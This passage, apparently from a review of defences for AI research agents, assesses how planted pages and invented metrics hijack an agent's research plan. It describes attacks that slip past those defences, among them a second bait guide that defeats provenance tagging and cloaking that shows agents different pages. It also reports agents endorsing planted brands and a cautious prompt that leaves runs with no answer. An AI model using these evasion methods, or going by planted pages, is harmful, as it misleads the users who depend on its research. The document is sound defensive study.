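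One reason is that a search for a measure of power stations is fairly close to a question about which power station to buy. Queries naming the metric had a median similarity to the root query of 0.42, against 0.60 for follow-up queries in clean runs, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The other reason is that general queries often returned the metric pages in the first round, before there were any follow-up queries to discard.

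The two results don't contradict each other, because one defence influences which questions the agent comes up with, while the other removes questions it has already written. The attacks also differ, since agenda seeding depends less than FORGE on extra subtasks. Repeating the root query might not help against agenda seeding, because looking up an important measure of power stations is a reasonable step in comparing them. Testing each defence against the other attack would show how much of the difference comes from the defences and how much from the attacks.

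*Harness Matters* (2026), a security study of agents that operate websites, also found that agents resisted malicious pages better when their planning stayed tied to the user's original goal. But a goal such as filling in a form rules out many more actions than an open research question does. Pan and colleagues add that an attacker could write documents that closely match the likely wording of the root query. These would still appear in the search results even if the agent never strayed from that query.

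### What a flagged query would mean in practice

A system could also use the similarity threshold as an alarm and leave the decision to a person. In Luo and colleagues' test, the threshold caught 39.2% of the queries naming the invented metric and 9.1% of normal queries. Suppose that attackers induce 1% of all queries in real use. (This share is invented, since nobody has measured the true one.) Out of 10,000 queries, 100 are then induced and 9,900 are normal. The alarm flags about 39 of the induced queries and 901 of the normal ones, so the share of flagged queries that are really induced is

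39.2 / (39.2 + 900.9) ≈ 4%

A reviewer would examine about 23 innocent flagged queries for each induced one, and would never see 61 of the 100 induced queries. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.1% to about 0.4% without the alarm missing any more induced queries.

The same alarm looks much better in the experiment because induced queries were common there. In the attacked runs, 240 of 1,066 follow-up queries named the metric. If the alarm flagged the other 826 at the normal rate, about 56% of its flags would be correct.

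Flagging whole runs doesn't solve the problem. A typical task for Google's agent takes about 80 queries, so a clean run would be flagged wrongly about seven times. If the flags were independent, the chance of a clean run with no flags would be 0.909⁸⁰, or about one in 2,000.

### Where a question came from

Luo and colleagues' own proposal, provenance tagging, checks who suggested a query rather than whether it is on topic. Suppose a buying guide mentions a "cabin balance index" and the school district's agent searches for it. Every page the agent finds will mention the index, so three pages may look like agreement that the index matters, even though a single guide prompted the search.

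The method looks for acronyms and capitalized phrases in each follow-up query. If only one site has mentioned the term so far, the method tags the query and labels the pages that the query leads to. It tells the agent not to let a criterion supported only by labelled pages decide the conclusion. This prevented eight of the attacker's 32 wins and caused no new ones, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.008). Without an attack, the agents still always picked the best product, and the false-tagging rate was 3.8%.

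However, the method works only if a single site has mentioned the term by the time the agent searches for it. Only 21.2% of the attacked runs triggered a tag. If the first round returns both the bait guide and a page about the metric, two sites already mention the term, so it isn't tagged. An attacker can arrange this by putting a second bait guide on another site. When Luo and colleagues did this, replacing one of the metric pages, tagging lowered the target's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs.

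Luo and colleagues suggest looking for stronger signs of independence, such as links between publishers, a page's editing history and the date when a term first appeared. Such checks would make a second source harder to fake. But the current method would still miss a question like "How much winter range can driver training recover?", which contains no special term to trace.

Neither team tested the more direct method of rerunning the planning step without the suspect page. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used the same technique without an attacker to find out which pages help an agent. For 1,000 questions that require facts from several documents, they deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read and reran the rest of the search.

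One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage didn't give the governor's party, but it did give her name, Linda Lingle, which the agent needed for its next query. About 36% of the documents the agent read similarly helped the search, even though they looked useless to a model given only the document and the question. Some of these effects may be noise, and the agent used a small model and could search at most four times. Still, the result suggests that honest pages often redirect a search, so a changed plan is only weak evidence of an attack.

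Reruns can also differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted page. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested whether saved snapshots of a simulated task would continue as the original run had. A fixed rule chose the actions, so no language model could add randomness. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

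Someone who compared only the copies would have concluded that the reruns were reliable. A fair test of a suspect page therefore also needs reruns with nothing removed, to show how much the plan varies anyway. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers, in which case testers have to rely on repeated runs instead.

Repeated runs take a lot of compute. If a subtask on driver training appeared in seven of ten reruns with the suspect page and two of ten without it, even that large difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). Testing each of 100 pages this way would take ten ordinary reruns and 1,000 with a page removed. The method makes more sense for one or two pages that prompted a decisive subtask.

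### Telling the agent to check its evidence

A developer can also ask the agent to be more careful. Luo and colleagues' verification prompt told it to cross-check sources, to distrust metrics reported by only a few sources or only by promotional ones, and to draw conclusions only from claims that several independent sources support. The prompt had the largest effect of their four defences, cutting the target's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8%. With Kimi-K3, the target's wins fell from six in 20 runs to none.

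The prompt also made the agents less likely to recommend any product. Without an attack, the share of runs that picked the best product fell from 100% to 86.2%, and to 76.2% with DeepSeek. Agents gave no top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. Under attack, they also picked the best product less often than they did without the prompt, so the prompt mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer.

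Whether the prompt is worth using also depends on how often runs are attacked. If 1% of 10,000 runs are under attack, the prompt prevents about 11 wins for the attacker, but it also prevents nearly 1,400 correct recommendations in the clean runs. That could be worthwhile if a wrong answer is dangerous and the user can easily do without an answer, but it doesn't seem worthwhile for choosing a robot vacuum.

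Bi and colleagues, whose benchmark tests agents on planted pages about invented brands, followed each run in more detail to see where checking fails. They recorded five states:

- **Exposure:** A planted page that names the brand appears among the search results or the pages the agent opens.
- **Adoption:** Before its final answer, the agent treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim that supports it.
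- **Verification:** The agent searches for independent evidence about the brand and opens a new page that the attacker didn't plant.
- **Endorsement:** The final answer presents the brand positively, even if only as "worth considering".
- **Recovery:** After adopting the brand, the agent verifies it and doesn't endorse it.

The researchers gave ten agents 120 shopping questions with a normal prompt and with one that urged caution. The planted pages made the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, within a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent evidence such as ratings and certificates.

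The cautious prompt raised the verification rate from about 2% to 17% of exposed runs. The verification rate was almost the same for all three kinds of page, but the endorsement rate under this prompt rose from 28.6% for bare assertions to 36.3% for natural-looking pages and 38.6% for corroborated ones. So false corroboration seems to have made the agents worse at seeing what was wrong with the evidence. Under the normal prompt, the agents' score for recognizing unreliable evidence, which an AI judge assigned on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for corroborated claims.

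Bi and colleagues' figures suggest that agents rarely verify a brand after adopting it but usually recover when they do, whereas the paper concludes that verification rarely leads to recovery. Under the cautious prompt, only 23 runs adopted a brand and then verified it, and 17 of these recovered. For nine of the agents, the judge found 331 runs with a visible adoption under this prompt. If the same definition of adoption applies to both counts, only about one in 14 of these runs went on to a proper check.

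Some agents evidently corrected themselves without meeting the strict definition of verification. The judge also scored recovery from 0 to 2, and Kimi-K3 averaged 1.89 while GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 0.19. Adoption could not be observed for the tenth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, because its records contain no text between the tool calls and the final answer.

The cautious prompt also helped some agents more than others. On pages with apparent corroboration, it lowered the endorsement rate from 51.6% to 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 46.8% to 42.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It added an average of 1.8 tool calls per question and 24.5% more tokens, and made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful. In the two models tested with and without extended reasoning, turning reasoning on reduced endorsements by 9 to 20 points. Luo and colleagues had turned reasoning off, which may have made their agents easier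 to mislead.

### Judging the evidence without the history

An agent tends to judge the results of its own queries too leniently. Zhang and colleagues, who measured this inertia bias, built NIS-Agent, which hides the agent's history at two points. When the agent chooses which pages to open, a filter receives the search results and a short description of the task, but not the steps that led to the search. When the agent reaches a possible answer, a second module reorganizes its reasoning into steps and checks each one separately against the facts that step relies on.

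With GPT-4o, NIS-Agent answered 61.8% of the 165 questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants, compared with 54.9% for the agent it was based on. It also used 33% fewer tokens. Its score fell to 59.4% without the filter and to 57.0% without the final check. These drops are only four and eight questions, so the test gives only a rough idea of each part's contribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a consistent result from *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared as outside material than as their own thought.

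NIS-Agent's tests had no attacker, so the results are evidence about bias but not about planted pages. Hiding the history can stop an agent from defending a bad query, but a convincing forgery can fool an agent just as easily without the history. Hiding it may even help an attacker if the history contains a reason for suspicion. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the filter can discard a relevant page.

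The final check can also miss questions the agent left out, because it tests whether each conclusion follows from the facts cited for it. For example, the school district's agent could cite the bus's rated range and the length of the longest route, and conclude that the bus can cover the route. A checker that looks only at these two facts may find nothing wrong, because the missing question about winter isn't a step in the argument.

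### Comparing a run with normal runs

A monitor can look for an unusual trajectory without knowing what caused it. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes such a monitor for agents in banks. The system records an agent's reasoning in approved test runs, collecting at least 500 samples for the riskiest agents, and raises an alarm when later reasoning differs too much from that record.

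The method is sensitive to the choice of threshold. In a simulation with 17 agents, a common way of setting the threshold flagged roughly 90% of the riskiest agents even though they were behaving normally. A corrected method separated normal agents from drifting ones, but the researchers had simulated the drift themselves.

A bank's agent may handle the same kind of request every day, but a research agent often gets a question that nobody has asked it before, so there is no record of normal runs on that question. Running the agent many times could create one, but a bias that affects every run would look normal. For example, if the agent never asks about winter, a run that omits winter won't stand out.

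### Checking the report against its sources

Citation checks can catch output-level corruption because it leaves a mismatch between a claim and its source, but they can't catch a question missing from the research plan. Luo and colleagues point out that these checks also miss planted pages, because the pages contain the cited claims.

An attacker could also show the agent one version of a page and human visitors another, a practice called cloaking. A reader who followed the citation would find a clean page and might assume the agent had made up the claim. Luo and colleagues found no study of this attack on research agents among the 34 they reviewed. They suggest fetching each cited page again from an independent location and comparing the versions. This would expose cloaking, but not a planted page that looks the same to everyone.

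### Reviewing the plan with people or other planners

To find a missing question, someone has to compare the plan with an idea of what it should contain. The user could do this, but Google's optional plan review covers only the initial plan. Some agents search before they draft a plan, so even the initial plan may contain a subtask that came from a planted page.

User review should work best when the user knows the subject. A fleet manager in a cold region would probably notice that the plan leaves out winter. Someone who asked the agent because they know little about buses might miss the omission, and might also approve a subtask on an invented index that sounds impressive.

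A product could extend this review beyond the start of a run by listing each new subtask with the page that prompted it. A person can't sensibly read 160 queries, but could look over a handful of new subtasks. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues had people review the agent's plan, so their results don't show how many bad subtasks users would catch or how many good ones they would delete.

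Independent planners could take over part of this work. Several models would each receive the root query, with no web pages, and list what a competent investigation should cover. If a subtask appears in their lists but not in the agent's plan, the agent may have wrongly left it out. A subtask that appears only in the agent's plan may come from planted material. For example, a metric that an attacker had just invented would not appear in any list written without the web.

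The main weakness is that the planners may share the same gaps, in which case three lists are hardly better than one. Using models from different companies might help, although research ideas from different models have turned out to be more alike than ideas from different people.

Planners without web access would also fail to list facts that nobody could know without searching, such as a new recall of the bus's brakes. A difference between the lists would therefore be a reason to look more closely, not to delete a subtask. A fair test of the method would include both invented criteria that the reviewers should question and real discoveries that they should accept.
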